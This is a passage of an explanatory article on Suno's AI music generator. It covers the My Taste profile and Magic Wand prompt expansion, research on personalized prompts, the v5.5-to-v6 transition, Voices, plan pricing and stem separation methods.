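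Ben mostly plays and makes electronic pop. The wand writes: "Upbeat indie folk over a steady dance beat, fingerpicked acoustic guitar, bright synth pads, breathy lead vocal, polished and spacious production, euphoric."

Both descriptions fit the entry, but the entry specified very little, so the instruments, singing and production all come from the profile. Without the wand, the base model would have filled the same gaps with whatever its training made likely for "upbeat folk", and neither Ana's nor Ben's profile would have affected the result.

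The *Suno Guide* compared short and long descriptions on v5.5 or earlier models. Ten generations from "rock, energetic" came out as generic pop-rock, and no two sounded related. Ten from a six-part description of raw garage rock shared a recognisable sound and differed mainly in melody and arrangement. These are one listener's impressions, but they fit the way conditioning works and suggest that the wand matters most when the user types very little. The guide advises against automatic expansion for anyone who has already written five or more descriptors, because it may dilute what they asked for.

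### Listening, making and wanting

Ana's case is easy because she makes the music she likes to hear. Many people listen to one kind of music, make another and want something else next. Suno's phrase "listening and creation habits" covers what they listen to and make, but they have to specify what they want next.

Suppose a parent has made 30 songs about dinosaurs and toothbrushing for a four-year-old, but listens to other users' doom metal in the evening. If the parent types "slow, heavy" into the Styles box, that could mean a stomping dinosaur song with a tuba or a metal song with detuned guitars, depending on who the song is for. A wand that blends the two might produce a metal lullaby with a glockenspiel, which would suit neither purpose. Typing "children's song, slow, heavy" would help more than editing the profile, because both halves of the profile are already accurate.

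My Taste is less useful to a producer who works for clients. After a month of country songs for a truck advertisement, the producer's creation history is full of country, and so is the listening history, because the producer has played every draft several times to check it. If the next client runs a spa, neither history suits the job, and the producer may as well turn My Taste off. The histories would help only with habits that carry over between jobs, such as a preference for sparse arrangements. Suno would have to separate those habits from the clients' requests, and it does not say that it tries to.

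Image researchers use similar kinds of evidence. According to *Premier*, a system called Tailored Visions has a language model infer a user's preferences from past prompts, which record what the user has tried to make, and rewrite the new prompt to match. Another system, ViPer, starts from pictures the user likes and dislikes and the user's comments on them. Comments can explain a choice, while a log showing that the producer played a country song nine times can't show that it was for work.

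Spotify faces the same problem when it relies on listening alone. In March 2026 it introduced an editable Taste Profile so that listeners could correct the preferences behind their recommendations. A parent whose account is full of nursery rhymes might use it, for example. Spotify's separate Studio app, described in *Meet Studio*, starts from what a person has listened to and watched, but also lets them say what they would like to hear and how often. In Suno, users say what they want by typing it before they click the wand.

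A listener can skip a bad recommendation on Spotify, but generating from a bad style description on Suno uses 10 credits. The user can avoid this by reading the description first and fixing it, which takes a few seconds.

### Do descriptions written from a profile work?

Suno has published no results for My Taste, but two research teams have built systems that do a similar job with Suno as the music generator. The simpler one, *TuneGenie* (Pandey, Arifdjanov and Tiwari, 2025), is a student project from the California Institute of Technology. It gave a language model a user's playlist and had it analyse the songs' rhythm, instruments, mood, production and lyrics. The model then wrote a style description of up to 1,000 characters without artists' names. A second step checked the description against the user's preferences, and a script typed it into Suno's website.

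Their published example shows how a description can leave out part of a user's taste. The playlist included Romanian folk songs, "Fast Car", "Little Talks" and dance tracks such as "Faded" and a remix of "Shake It To The Max". The language model's reasoning mentioned the electronic remixes, but its description specified wistful, mid-tempo indie folk with acoustic guitar, piano, strings and an intimate female voice. Because a single description can cover only one kind of song, it either narrows a broad taste to one part or blends it into an average. Pandey and colleagues report that the generated songs fell within the cluster of the user's preferred music on a similarity plot, but they had not finished their test with volunteers.

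For a test in *PAG-Agent*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 100 people from several countries. Each person listed ten favourite songs and gave personal details such as age, occupation, cultural background and personality type. A language model that can process audio analysed eight of each person's songs and combined them with the personal details into a structured profile, which summarised the person's taste and listed its main stylistic traits and styles to avoid. Another step turned the profile into instructions for the tracks of an album. Either Suno v5 or the open model ACE-Step then generated the music.

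The team compared this with two simpler methods. One used a generic prompt with no information about the user. The other gave a language model the same songs and personal details but had it write the music prompt without first making a profile. Fifty of the participants then rated albums from 1 to 5 without knowing that the music was tailored to them.

| Method | How much listeners liked it | Musical quality, apart from taste |
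|---|---|---|
| Generic prompt | 3.68 | 4.30 |
| Prompt written directly from the user's information | 4.12 | 4.42 |
| Prompt written from a structured profile | 4.76 | 4.40 |

Using information about the listener raised the preference score by 0.44, and organising that information into a profile first raised it by another 0.64. Quality hardly changed, so the listeners weren't simply responding to better music. This is the best evidence that a feature like My Taste can work, because the experiment changed only the prompts, not the generator.

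Mao and colleagues also scored the albums automatically. A language model rated each person's taste, and separately each album, on six scales with five levels each, including energy, emotional tone and musical sophistication. The score multiplies the similarity of the two written assessments on each scale by a weight that depends on Δ, the number of levels between them:

weight = 1 + e/10 − 0.1 × e^(Δ+1) / (Δ+1)

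An exact match gets a weight of 1, a miss by one level gets 0.90, and a miss by two levels gets 0.60. A miss by four levels gets −1.70, so one complete mismatch can cancel out more than one perfect match. Across the participants, this score had a correlation of 0.64 with how much people liked the music, so it is a useful but imperfect substitute for asking them.

On a subset of 25 people, the score was 0.60 when the system had only their favourite songs, 0.61 with only their personal details and 0.74 with both. The test favoured prompts written from both, because the team's reference for each person's taste also came from both. The gap may therefore overstate the disadvantage for My Taste, which Suno has described as using habits and not personal details. The songs were favourites that people had deliberately picked, which is cleaner evidence than a log containing every draft the producer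 checked.

Energy scored 0.79, much higher than musical sophistication at 0.60. Energy is easier to describe in a prompt, and a generator may have trouble producing sophistication even when the prompt specifies it.

The experiment measured whether people liked the music. It couldn't measure whether they got what they asked for, because the whole request came from the profile. A wand user has typed something and may have a definite sound in mind. The image study *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024) comes closer to that situation. Participants wrote prompts to reproduce a target picture as exactly as they could. They did better with the image generator DALL-E 3 than with its predecessor, but lost 58% of that advantage (95% confidence interval: 40% to 76%) when GPT-4 rewrote their prompts without their knowledge.

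That rewriting was neither personalized nor visible, and the participants had an exact target, so the figure doesn't apply to the wand. The two studies are still consistent, since rewriting helps people who are open to anything they will like and hinders those who already know what they want. Because the wand shows its text, the second group can at least undo changes they don't want.

### When the profile learns from its own suggestions

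My Taste influences the songs people make, and those songs become part of the history behind My Taste. Suppose a user picks synth-pop for 60% of songs unaided, and the wand adds it to half of all prompts, regardless of what the user typed. Synth-pop then appears in that half and in 60% of the other half:

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8

Its share rises from 60% to 80%. If Suno counts finished style descriptions as creation habits, the profile now records a stronger preference than the user has.

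If the user's own choices stay at 60% synth-pop and the wand keeps adding it to half of the prompts, synth-pop's total share stays at 80%. The share rises if the user gets used to synth-pop and starts choosing it more often. For example, if the user's unaided share moves a fifth of the way towards the previous month's total each month, it rises from 60% to 64% and then to about 68%, while the total rises from 80% to 82% and then to about 84%. After ten months, the unaided share is about 86% and the total about 93%. A user who gets bored with synth-pop would choose it less often, and the share would fall.

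The jump to 80% also depends on the wand always adding the favourite, as it does in this example. If the user clicks the wand for half of all prompts and it instead adds synth-pop at the 60% rate in the profile, the total is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6, which is still 60%. The loop then has no effect unless the user's taste changes for some other reason. Suno could also keep the jump from feeding back into the profile by recording only the words people type. It has not said how the wand uses the profile or whether the profile records the words the wand adds.

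Research on recommender systems gives some idea of what happens over longer periods. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) simulated two years of choices, starting from the histories of 366 listeners on the music site Last.fm and 1,021 Amazon shoppers. Each simulated person took a recommendation with a fixed probability and otherwise chose unaided, much as a Suno user may or may not click the wand. The team tried probabilities from 0 to 100% with eight recommenders, which they retrained every month on the new choices.

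Individual diversity, measured by how evenly people spread their choices over what they consumed, fell steadily over the 24 months at every probability. But on Last.fm, people who relied more on recommendations ended up with more varied listening than people who relied on them less, because the recommendations made their listening broader at the start, before it narrowed.

Some of that narrowing was unrelated to recommendations, since it also occurred when nobody followed any. When the simulated people chose for themselves, 40% of their options came from things they had already consumed most, which would tend to make their choices repetitive. The study is therefore better evidence that habits narrow over time than that recommenders cause the narrowing. Finding out how far My Taste users' choices would drift without the feature requires data on real users.

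The wand also differs from these recommenders because it writes something new instead of ranking a fixed list. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared two traditional recommenders with two generative ones, which produce a sequence of codes for each suggestion much as a music model produces tokens. Language models simulated 5,000 customers shopping for office products and 20,000 shopping for toys. Over 15 rounds of suggesting, choosing and retraining, the generative systems generally kept each customer's suggestions broader than the traditional ones did. Their suggestions could still narrow, because the range of codes they produced could shrink. Larger models kept more of that range and were less likely to lose niche products.

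Results from simulated toy shoppers are weak evidence about songwriters, but the wand may plausibly be less confining than a ranked list because it can pair the same genre with a different mood, instrument or era each time, even if synth-pop appears in every description. A user who notices the same words recurring can delete them before generating, or remove them from the profile.

### The Variety slider

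Version 6 added a second feature that changes style descriptions, the Variety slider. According to Suno's v6 FAQ, it makes the output more varied "by adjusting and updating your style prompts". Users who want full control of their style tags can set the slider to 0.

The wand acts once, when the user clicks it, and puts its text in the box for the user to check. The Variety slider applies when the user generates a song, so it can alter a description the user has already approved, including one the wand wrote. Suno does not explain how much each slider position changes the description, whether the changes draw on My Taste, or whether users can see the altered text. If they can't, the slider is closer than the wand to the silent rewriting that did so badly in the image study.

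This matters most to people like the client producer. Suppose a client has approved "slow jazz, brushed snare, upright bass, no reverb on the vocal" and wants five songs in that style. With Variety above 0, one of the five might have sticks instead of brushes, and the producer could not tell whether the music model had ignored the description or the slider had changed it. It also matters to anyone trying to learn what a word does, because replacing "upright bass" with "electric bass" is a fair test only if the rest of the description stays the same.

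Setting Variety to 0 keeps the text the same, but two songs generated from identical text will still differ. A separate, older slider, Style Influence, controls how closely the model follows the text. Suno's *How to Use* describes it as running from Loose to Strong. A third slider, Weirdness, runs from Safe to Chaos, with the normal result at 50%.

A high Variety setting suits someone looking for ideas. It might also counteract the synth-pop loop by moving descriptions away from the user's favourites, unless its changes come from the same profile. Someone who wants an exact sound is better off writing the description by hand, or editing what the wand produces, and setting Variety to 0 before spending any credits.

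## How v5.5 differs from earlier Suno versions and from v6

Before v5.5, people who wanted Suno to make music like their own had to describe it in words or supply recordings, usually one at a time. Suno added the tools to do this gradually between 2024 and 2025.

### From text to playlists

In early 2024, users controlled a song mainly through its lyrics and style description. The early version of v3 made clips of up to two minutes. Suno's release log, *What's New*, warns subscribers who tried it that it struggled with requests for a particular key or tempo and was prone to "hallucination" when the prompt was short.

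Later that year Suno let users upload or record 6 to 60 seconds of sound and extend it into a song. Autoregressive models are well suited to this because they can use the recording's tokens as the start of the song and predict what follows. A guitarist could upload a riff and have Suno continue it with a band, but had to upload it again for the next song.

Covers followed on 12 September 2024. A Cover keeps the melody of an existing song and changes its style. Saadeddine (2024) wrote in *Introducing Covers* that the source could be anything from a voice memo to a finished production, so a user could hum a tune and turn it into a disco track. In its release note *Covers* (2024), Suno admitted that the feature sometimes returned the original song unchanged.

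Suno introduced Personas, which do roughly the reverse, on 31 October 2024. According to Suno's *Introducing Personas* (2024), a Persona saves the vocals, style and "vibe" of one song and applies them to new lyrics and melodies. Users could keep a Persona private or publish it for others. Suno moved both features to v4 on 19 November, according to *Introducing v4* (2024).

The next version, v4.5, came out on 1 May 2025. Suno's *Introducing v4.5* (2025) describes a "prompt enhancement helper" that expanded a genre into a detailed style description. It worked much like today's Magic Wand, but without a taste profile. Users could also combine a Cover with a Persona, taking the melody from one song and the singer and style from another.

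On 3 June 2025, Suno raised the maximum length of uploads to eight minutes, enough for almost any complete song. The same update, described in Suno's *A whole new level of creative control* (2025), added stem extraction, a section-by-section editor and three sliders. Two of the sliders, Weirdness and Style Influence, are available for any song. The third, Audio Influence, appears only when the user has attached a recording and controls how closely the new song follows that recording.

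Suno has not explained how the sliders work, but many generators use a method called classifier-free guidance. The model calculates the probability of the next token u twice, once with the condition c and once without it, and then exaggerates the difference:

p_w(u) ∝ p(u | c)^w × p(u)^(1 − w)

Here w is the strength, and ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose the model is choosing between a late snare and one on the beat, and it gives the late snare a probability of 5% without the uploaded recording and 20% with it. Setting w to 0 ignores the recording, so the probability stays at 5%, and setting w to 1 gives 20%. At 2, the probability rises to 54%, because the method amplifies the recording's influence beyond its normal level.

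Soon afterwards, Suno released v4.5+ with a feature called Inspire. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno is getting more advanced* reports that Inspire creates songs based on a user's playlist. Suno's *Inspire* explains that the system works out the playlist's mood, tempo and instrumentation and uses them in a new song. Inspire was the closest thing to a Custom Model before v5.5 because it could draw on several songs at once. But the playlist had to contain songs made with Suno, whereas Custom Models are for music made elsewhere.

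Version 5 came out in September 2025, according to Contrary Research, which credits it with more coherent song structure and a memory for voices and instruments that lasts from one song to the next. Suno's release note lists clearer audio, more natural vocals and better understanding of genres as improvements, but doesn't mention this memory.

*Suno ai music generator v5 review*, a Verge review reposted by Techyes, describes testing v5's Cover feature on a song from the reviewer's own EP, recorded in a living room at three in the morning. Suno turned parts of a guitar solo into a synth motif and big chord pads into driving arpeggios. The reviewer quite liked the results, but none had the raw, lo-fi character of the original. The covers kept the tune, as they are supposed to, but not the sound, which held most of what made the recording personal.

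Suno released v5.5 on 26 March 2026. O'Brien (2026), in *Suno leans into customization with v5.5*, writes that earlier updates had mostly improved fidelity and vocals, while this one gave users more control.

### What each feature keeps

All these features make a new song resemble something the user already has, but they differ in what they take from it. Reference audio is the general term for a recording that a user attaches to a request as a guide.

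| Feature | Source | What carries over | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover | One song or recording | Melody, and the lyrics unless the user changes them | One request |
| Reference audio | One recording, or several in v6 | Whatever the user asks for, such as a riff or a mood | One request |
| Inspire | A playlist of the user's Suno songs | Mood, tempo and instrumentation | One request, though the user can choose the playlist again |
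| Persona | One song | Vocals and style | Saved for later songs |
| Voices | A recording of the user's voice | The voice | Saved for later songs |
| Custom Model | At least six of the user's own tracks | The style the tracks share | Saved, and moved to v6 when v5.5 ended |

Suppose a songwriter has ten home recordings and an unfinished chorus on their phone. A Cover can turn the chorus into a full arrangement with the same tune. If the songwriter likes the singer in one result, a Persona can reuse that singer and sound in the next song. Neither feature is trained on the ten home recordings. The songwriter would need a Custom Model for that, and Voices to have the songs sung in their own voice.

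eesel AI's *Suno review (2026)* reports complaints that saved Personas began producing a generic voice for the genre after an update in May 2026. This is weak evidence of a general problem, because the review quotes one Reddit user and Suno has not acknowledged a fault. But a Persona depends on the model that uses it, so a change to the model could plausibly have this effect.

### How Voices works

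Voices lets users have their own voice on generated songs without performing them. Its button replaced the Personas button in the Create menu, but according to Suno's *Voices FAQ*, "Style Personas" are still available in the Voices menu.

To set up a voice, the user clicks Add Voice and then Create Voice. According to Suno's *Voices*, the source can be a song in the user's library that already contains their voice, a live recording or an uploaded file. The recording can last from 15 seconds to 4 minutes, and the user can pick the best two minutes of it, though RouteNote's *Suno brings Voices to its mobile app for iOS and Android* gives a minimum of one minute. Unaccompanied singing works best, but Suno can separate the vocal from a finished track.

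The user then reads a short phrase aloud, and the system checks that the words match and that the speaker is the singer in the recording. Shulman says the phrase is random, so someone with old recordings of a singer, such as a star's isolated vocals, is unlikely to have a clip of the singer reading it.

Suno has not published how it compares the two recordings. Speaker verification systems usually convert each recording into a list of numbers that represents the voice, then accept the pair if the lists are similar enough. The comparison is harder when one recording is sung, because people change their pitch and tone when they sing. Requiring a very close match would reject some users who speak in a low voice and sing in falsetto, but accepting looser matches would make it easier for impostors to get through.

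O'Brien suggests that people might fool the check with existing AI models of celebrity voices. A voice clone can read any sentence, so a random phrase doesn't prevent this. Suno would also have to detect synthetic speech, and it has not said whether it does or how often the check fails.

After passing the check, the user can add a name, an image and a skill level. They must also confirm that they have the right to use the voice. To make a song, they select the voice, write lyrics and a style description as usual, and set Audio Influence fairly high. Suno suggests raising it further if the singer doesn't sound like the user. For a better recording, *Your Voice, Reimagined* (Phipps, 2026) recommends a quiet place with little echo, such as a parked car.

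Only the owner can use a voice to create new songs from scratch. But if the owner publishes a song or shares its link and allows remixes, other users can remix or cover it, and the owner's voice may appear in their versions. To prevent this, the owner has to turn off remixing for every shared song. Voices is limited to adults and is not available everywhere.

The Audio Influence slider suggests that Voices conditions the generator on a recording instead of fine-tuning it, though O'Brien describes the feature as training the vocal model. If so, Suno has a technical reason to keep Voices separate from Custom Models, because two minutes of singing may be enough to identify a voice but reveals little about how someone arranges a song.

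Consent is also an issue, because a producer may own six recordings outright without being the singer on any of them. The spoken phrase addresses this, but it would make no sense for an instrumental album. Separate features also let a folk singer try a techno track with their own voice, or a techno producer use a Custom Model with one of Suno's singers. Suno's instructions do not cover whether a user can apply a saved voice and a Custom Model to the same song.

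### Did v5.5 sound better than v5?

Suno promises "richer arrangements, sharper vocals, and more dynamic sound across every genre" in its release note. The Decoder's *Suno 5.5 lets users sing their own AI-generated songs* also mentions improved sound quality, but does not compare it with v5.

*Suno v5.5 Review for Creators* reports that some users welcomed the extra control while others heard hiss, clipping and distortion. Its author, Whittaker, sells Suno training courses and collected reactions instead of measuring the audio, so the review shows that people complained but not how common the faults were.

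No published blind test or benchmark appears to compare v5.5 with v5. Listeners ranked the open generator ACE-Step 1.5 between v4.5 and v5, but they did not hear v5.5. Scientific American describes a study with thousands of Suno songs from Reddit, but its participants were trying to tell AI music from human music. A model could do well on that test by making ordinary pop that people wouldn't want to hear again.

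A fair comparison would give both versions the same lyrics and style descriptions, match the loudness of the results and ask people to choose between songs without knowing which version made each one. Researchers can no longer generate songs for such a test, because Suno has retired both models. They could compare songs that users kept, but users tend to delete their failures, so a version that produced one good song in ten could look as good as one that produced nine in ten.

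### The move to v6

Suno released v6 on 9 September 2026 as three models. *Introducing v6* (Shulman, 2026) describes the main one, v6, as precise and reliable. Subscribers can use it and v6-wild, which is less predictable. Suno's product chief, Jack Brody, told Engadget that musicians often want a "brainstorming partner" more than the single best result (*Suno trained its v6 AI music models*). Everyone can use the third model, v6-mini, which is faster.

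Suno trained v6 "entirely from scratch" on different data instead of refining v5.5, according to Brody in Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models* (2026). The data included licensed recordings, though none from Universal or Sony, and "user data", which Suno says means people's choices between pairs of songs, not the audio they upload. Asked how v6 could be better without Universal's and Sony's recordings, Brody said much of the improvement came from the models' design and from tuning them on users' preferences. That is plausible, but Brody declined to tell Engadget how the models work.

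Version 6 also changed how people edit songs. The 2024 Replace Section tool required the user to open an editor, select 10 to 30 seconds, change the lyrics and choose between two new versions. In v6, the user can ask for a gospel choir in the chorus or a change to one word of the lyrics, and Suno is supposed to leave the rest alone. The user can also ask it to isolate a guitar riff from 45 seconds into a song and build a beat around it. In Simple mode, Suno selects the tool for each request, such as a cover or an extension.

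A single request can now combine text, audio, images and video. For example, someone could submit a voice memo, a photograph of a beach and a diary page, and explain how to use each one. Standard songs cost the same as before, but Suno charges more for requests with many images or videos and for Max Mode. It recommends Max Mode for songs over two minutes, covers that should stay close to the original, and tracks that need consistent vocals and style throughout.

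### What users lost with v5.5

Suno retired every earlier model when it launched v6, as it had agreed to do in its settlement with Warner Music, according to Constantin's *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* (2026). The old models disappeared from the menu at once, even for paying subscribers, according to Digimuziek's *Suno v6* (2026). A year earlier, Suno's *Model Availability Update* (2025) had given free users two to four weeks' notice that they would lose v2 and v3.

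Existing songs did not change. Their owners can still play, share, remaster and cover them, but Suno makes any new version with v6. Suno also upgraded all Custom Models to v6 automatically. Because it trained v6 from scratch, it probably had to rebuild each Custom Model, and the rebuilt models may sound different.

The change is most awkward for someone in the middle of a project. Suppose a musician had finished eight songs of a ten-song album with a v5.5 Custom Model. The last two must come from v6, and listeners may notice if the drums are drier or the singer sounds younger. The musician could remake the first eight as v6 covers. At 10 credits an attempt and five attempts per song, that would take 400 credits and produce 80 versions to listen to. Max Mode might bring the covers closer to the originals, but it would use more credits. Even a cover that kept the melody perfectly might lose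 the performance that made the musician choose the original.

It may be better to leave the eight songs as they are and use them as references for the other two. With v6, the musician can ask for drums like those on one old song and vocals like those on another. This should help with traits that are easy to hear, but it does not bring back the old model's defaults, such as how it ended songs or filled in details missing from the style description.

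People who never made a Custom Model may also have lost sounds they worked to get. A user may have learned through dozens of attempts that "dusty soul, close vocal" gave exactly the right sound in v5.5, but the same words may produce a different sound in v6. Suno says v6 supports all the ways people liked to work with past models, and it offers a tutorial on reproducing their results. The tutorial may help users recover a general style, but probably not the exact sound.

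Digimuziek warns that people who copy their v5 prompts into v6 will be disappointed. It advises them to put directions for each section in the lyrics and to list anything they don't want in the separate Exclude Styles box, because v6 may respond to "no male vocals" by adding them. It also says that two songs from the same request can differ more than songs made before and after a deliberate change to the prompt. Digimuziek presents no test results and lists a commercial prompt guide among its sources, so its advice is worth trying but doesn't show how v6 behaves in general.

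Digimuziek's claim that Suno ignores half of the style description's authority at the default Style Influence setting of 50% is more doubtful, because a slider's midpoint need not mean half strength. In the guidance formula, for instance, 50% could correspond to a w of 1, which applies the description at its normal strength.

Early comments on Product Hunt's *Suno v6* were mostly favourable, but people who comment on a launch page are often enthusiasts. One user praised how easily Suno blends genres such as dark synthwave and bluegrass. In Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG*, the singer-songwriter Ali Gatie said Suno had been unimpressive several years ago but had improved enough to be useful for demos. Gatie, who now lets fans remix original songs on Suno, was describing the service over several years, not comparing v6 with v5.5. No reliable survey shows how many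 users prefer v6 or miss the old models.

### Changes since September

According to its release log, Suno has added several features since the launch, including Speech, which generates spoken words and a soundtrack together, and a test version of a connector that lets people make songs inside assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT. The *Suno Guide* also lists MIDI, a format that stores notes instead of sound, as a starting point for songs. This gives composers another way to supply a melody without recording it.

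Custom Models were private when Suno introduced them, but Premier subscribers can now share theirs with collaborators. A band can build one model from its recordings and let every member write with it. Suno says the shareable models accept "2x the inputs", which presumably means twice as many tracks, although its original instructions gave no maximum.

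## What each plan includes and where stem separation falls

Sharing a Custom Model takes a Premier plan, but making one does not. Pro and Premier subscribers can each create up to three, and My Taste is for everyone, so Pro is enough for all the personalization that came with v5.5. Premier mainly adds more credits, a browser-based audio editor called Suno Studio, and one extra kind of stem separation. (A stem is one separated part of a recording, such as the vocal, drums or bass.)

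### The plans in spring and now

The table compares Suno's price list from April 2026 with the plans in November. A single entry means nothing changed. The November details come mostly from three sites that track Suno's pricing page: CostBench's *Suno Free Plan 2026* (2026), Toolradar's *Suno Pricing 2026* (2026) and *Suno Reviews, Pricing & Alternatives*.

| | Free | Pro | Premier |
|---|---|---|---|
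| Price | $0 | $10 a month, or $96 a year | $30 a month, or $288 a year |
| Credits | 50 a day | 2,500 a month | 10,000 a month |
| Base model | Spring: v4.5-all. Now: v6-mini | Spring: v5.5. Now: v6 and v6-wild | Spring: v5.5. Now: v6 and v6-wild |
| Longest upload | 8 minutes | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Commercial use | No | Spring: songs made on the plan. Now: songs downloaded on the plan | Same as Pro |
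| My Taste | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Custom Models | No | Yes | Spring: yes. Now: yes, with sharing |
| Voices | No | Yes | Yes |
| Suno Studio | No | No | Yes |
| Stem separation | No | Spring: up to 12 stems. Now: Auto Split and Split from Mix | Spring: up to 12 stems. Now: Auto Split, Split from Mix and Advanced Split |
| Song downloads | Spring: no cap. Now: 7 in total on older accounts | Spring: no cap. Now: 20 a month | Spring: no cap. Now: 60 a month, plus unlimited downloads from Studio |

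The November listings mention Voices without assigning it to a plan, so that row relies on Suno's price list from June.

Prices and credits stayed the same, but Suno capped downloads on 3 September 2026. The company argues in *An update to our downloads policy and Terms of Service* (2026) that caps make it harder for "bad actors" to export music in bulk. People can still play and share their songs on Suno without limit. According to Suno's *Upcoming Changes FAQ*, a song counts as one download no matter how many times or in how many formats the user saves it, and that download includes its stems.

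Free accounts opened before 3 September get seven lifetime downloads. Newer ones get only occasional trial downloads, according to *Suno Download Limits* (2026), a summary of Suno's help pages by Mubert, a rival music service. Subscribers can buy extra downloads. Mubert found no official price, but Roo Knows, a newsletter that also sells Suno prompts, found them on Suno's purchase screen at $2.99 each, with no discount for packs of five or ten.

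Roo Knows correctly calculates that 20 downloaded songs use only 100 of Pro's 2,500 credits, so the other 96% can only go to drafts. But drafts are a normal part of making a song. Someone who tries 25 versions of each song before choosing one would use the credits and the downloads at the same rate.

In November Suno added a fourth plan, Platinum, above Premier. It costs $120 a month, or $100 with annual billing, and includes 15,000 song credits and 120 downloads (Hans, 2026, *Suno Visuals de muziekgenerator maakt nu ook videoclips*). It also includes 20,000 credits for Visuals, a new tool that makes video clips for songs. Suno sells Visuals credits separately from song credits (Brody, 2026, *Introducing Visuals*).

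### What a credit costs

Dividing each plan's price by its song credits gives the cost of a credit to someone who uses the whole allowance.

| Plan | Monthly billing | Annual billing |
|---|---|---|
| Pro | 0.40 cents | 0.32 cents |
| Premier | 0.30 cents | 0.24 cents |
| Platinum | 0.80 cents | 0.67 cents |

A standard 10-credit generation therefore costs 4 cents on Pro and 3 cents on Premier with monthly billing. Platinum looks expensive because the table leaves out its video credits. Hans gives a price of $99.99 for 20,000 of those, which leaves about $20 for the 15,000 song credits, or 0.13 cents each. Platinum is a good deal for people who would buy the video credits anyway, but a poor one for most people who only want songs.

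Premier's credits are cheaper than Pro's only if the subscriber uses enough of them. Suno's App Store listing offers extra credits at $4 for 500 and $16 for 2,000. A Pro subscriber who buys one pack of each has 5,000 credits for $30, the price of Premier. Premier is cheaper for anyone who regularly needs more than that, while someone who needs 3,000 a month would pay $14 for Pro and one small pack. Purchased credits don't expire, but using them requires an active subscription. Unused monthly credits disappear at the end of each billing cycle.

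The choice between Pro and Premier can also depend on how many downloads a subscriber needs each month. Each extra download costs $2.99, so Pro costs $27.94 for 26 downloads and $30.93 for 27, which makes Premier cheaper at 27 or more.

According to Suno's *What happens if I use all of my paid credits?*, subscribers who run out get the free plan's 50 credits a day from the next day until their billing cycle ends. A Pro subscriber who runs out halfway through a 30-day cycle gets up to 750 more credits, enough for 150 songs.

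Custom Models also use credits. Roo Knows reports that creating one in v6 takes 100, the same as ten generations. Filling all three slots would use 12% of a month's credits on Pro and 3% on Premier. Each model costs 40 cents on Pro, which is unlikely to discourage anyone from rebuilding one with better tracks.

### Both paid plans can separate stems

Suno's April 2026 price list included stem separation in both Pro and Premier, with up to 12 vocal and instrument stems per song. Both plans had offered stem extraction since June 2025, at first with eight stems. Some guides wrongly reserve it for Premier. AI Tools Atlas, for example, lists it among Premier's features but not Pro's in a comparison dated March 2026, when both plans already had it.

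The confusion may come from Suno Studio, which works with stems and does require Premier. On 11 June 2026, Suno replaced its two stem separation options with three. Suno's *Stem Separation improvements* (2026) lists one as new, one as updated and one as unchanged. Only the new one, Advanced Split, requires Premier. The June price list also put Advanced Split under Pro, but that was probably a mistake, because the same list gave Pro two types of separation and Premier three.

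Auto Split, the unchanged option, divides a song into up to 12 stems at once, such as drums, bass, guitar, keyboards and woodwinds. Suno's *Advanced Stem Separation* reports that Auto Split sometimes mislabels the stems.

Split from Mix replaced a tool that could only separate the vocal from the instruments. The user picks an instrument or voice from a menu and gets two tracks, one with that part alone and the other with everything else. A singer can use a song without its vocals as a backing track on stage, and a drummer can practise over a song without its drums.

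Advanced Split extracts the instruments a user chooses from a list of nearly 100, including the theremin and the didgeridoo. It can separate a cello from a violin, where a broader tool might return one stem for all the strings. Suno says some of the most specific options are still in development.

Suno also warns that asking for an instrument that isn't in the song may use credits without producing a usable stem. This is an easy mistake with generated music, because the style description may mention a banjo that the model never added. Listening for the instrument first can prevent this.

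### Cutting a song apart or playing it again

A finished song is a single recording in which all the parts overlap. To separate them, a computer must first learn what each instrument sounds like. Minvielle explains in *3 Best Stem Separation Software* that modern tools learn this from thousands of multitrack recordings, which have each part on its own track.

A common method uses masks. The computer divides the song into short moments and narrow bands of frequency, and estimates how much of the sound in each belongs to each part. If X(t, f) is the mix at time t and frequency f, the estimate of stem i is

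Sᵢ(t, f) = Mᵢ(t, f) × X(t, f)

where the masks M₁ to Mₙ are fractions that add up to 1. Suppose a guitar and a singer hit the same note, and the computer gives 70% of the sound to the guitar and 30% to the singer. If the true split was 50–50, some of the voice will end up in the guitar stem, a fault known as bleed. But 70% and 30% still make 100%, so playing the two stems together restores the original. Sound On Sound describes this property in Logic Pro's Stem Splitter, which separates a song into four parts that add up exactly to the original file. A user can therefore make the vocal a little louder even when the separation is imperfect.

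According to Suno's *We've made improvements to Stem Separation* (2026), its latest model instead generates each stem from scratch, based on the song. A guitar stem made this way should not contain traces of the singer, which Dubspot considers the main attraction for producers who want to add real instruments or process a clean vocal. Suno's announcement describes all its stems this way, but its release note calls Auto Split the "classic model", so that option may still use the older method.

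However, a regenerated stem is an imitation of the original part and may differ from it. Suppose the new guitar is half a millisecond late. A 1,000 Hz tone completes a cycle every millisecond, so the new wave peaks when the original is at its lowest point. Subtracting the new guitar from the mix would then double that tone's amplitude instead of removing it. Suno therefore probably generates the rest of the mix too, and the two tracks may not add up exactly to the original song.

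If the model put the regenerated snare back on the beat, the producer with the late snare would get a drum stem that was cleaner than the original but had lost the habitual late timing that made it personal. The producer can check by playing the stem alongside the original song.

### What separation costs

Auto Split uses 50 credits, the same as five generations. With monthly billing, that costs 20 cents on Pro or 15 cents on Premier. Split from Mix uses 10 credits for each of its two tracks, or 20 in total.

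Suno's June instructions also list Advanced Split at 20 credits per instrument, because each comes with a complement. Isolating four instruments would therefore cost 80 credits, or eight generations. A newer page, Suno's *How do I get stems?*, lists only a rate of 10 credits per stem. If users can now extract an instrument without its complement, isolating four would cost 40 credits.

Auto Split is cheaper than Advanced Split for three or more instruments when Advanced Split costs 20 credits per instrument, and for six or more when it costs 10. It makes sense to try Auto Split first and pay for Advanced Split only if an instrument is missing or two instruments share a stem.

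### Replacing a generated part with a real one

A Custom Model can generate drums in the producer's style, but the producer may still want to play the part themselves. Recording over the finished song would leave both performances audible, with the snares slightly out of time. For 20 credits, Split from Mix separates the generated drums from the complement, which is the rest of the mix. The producer then records new drums over the complement and can use the generated drum stem as a guide before muting it.

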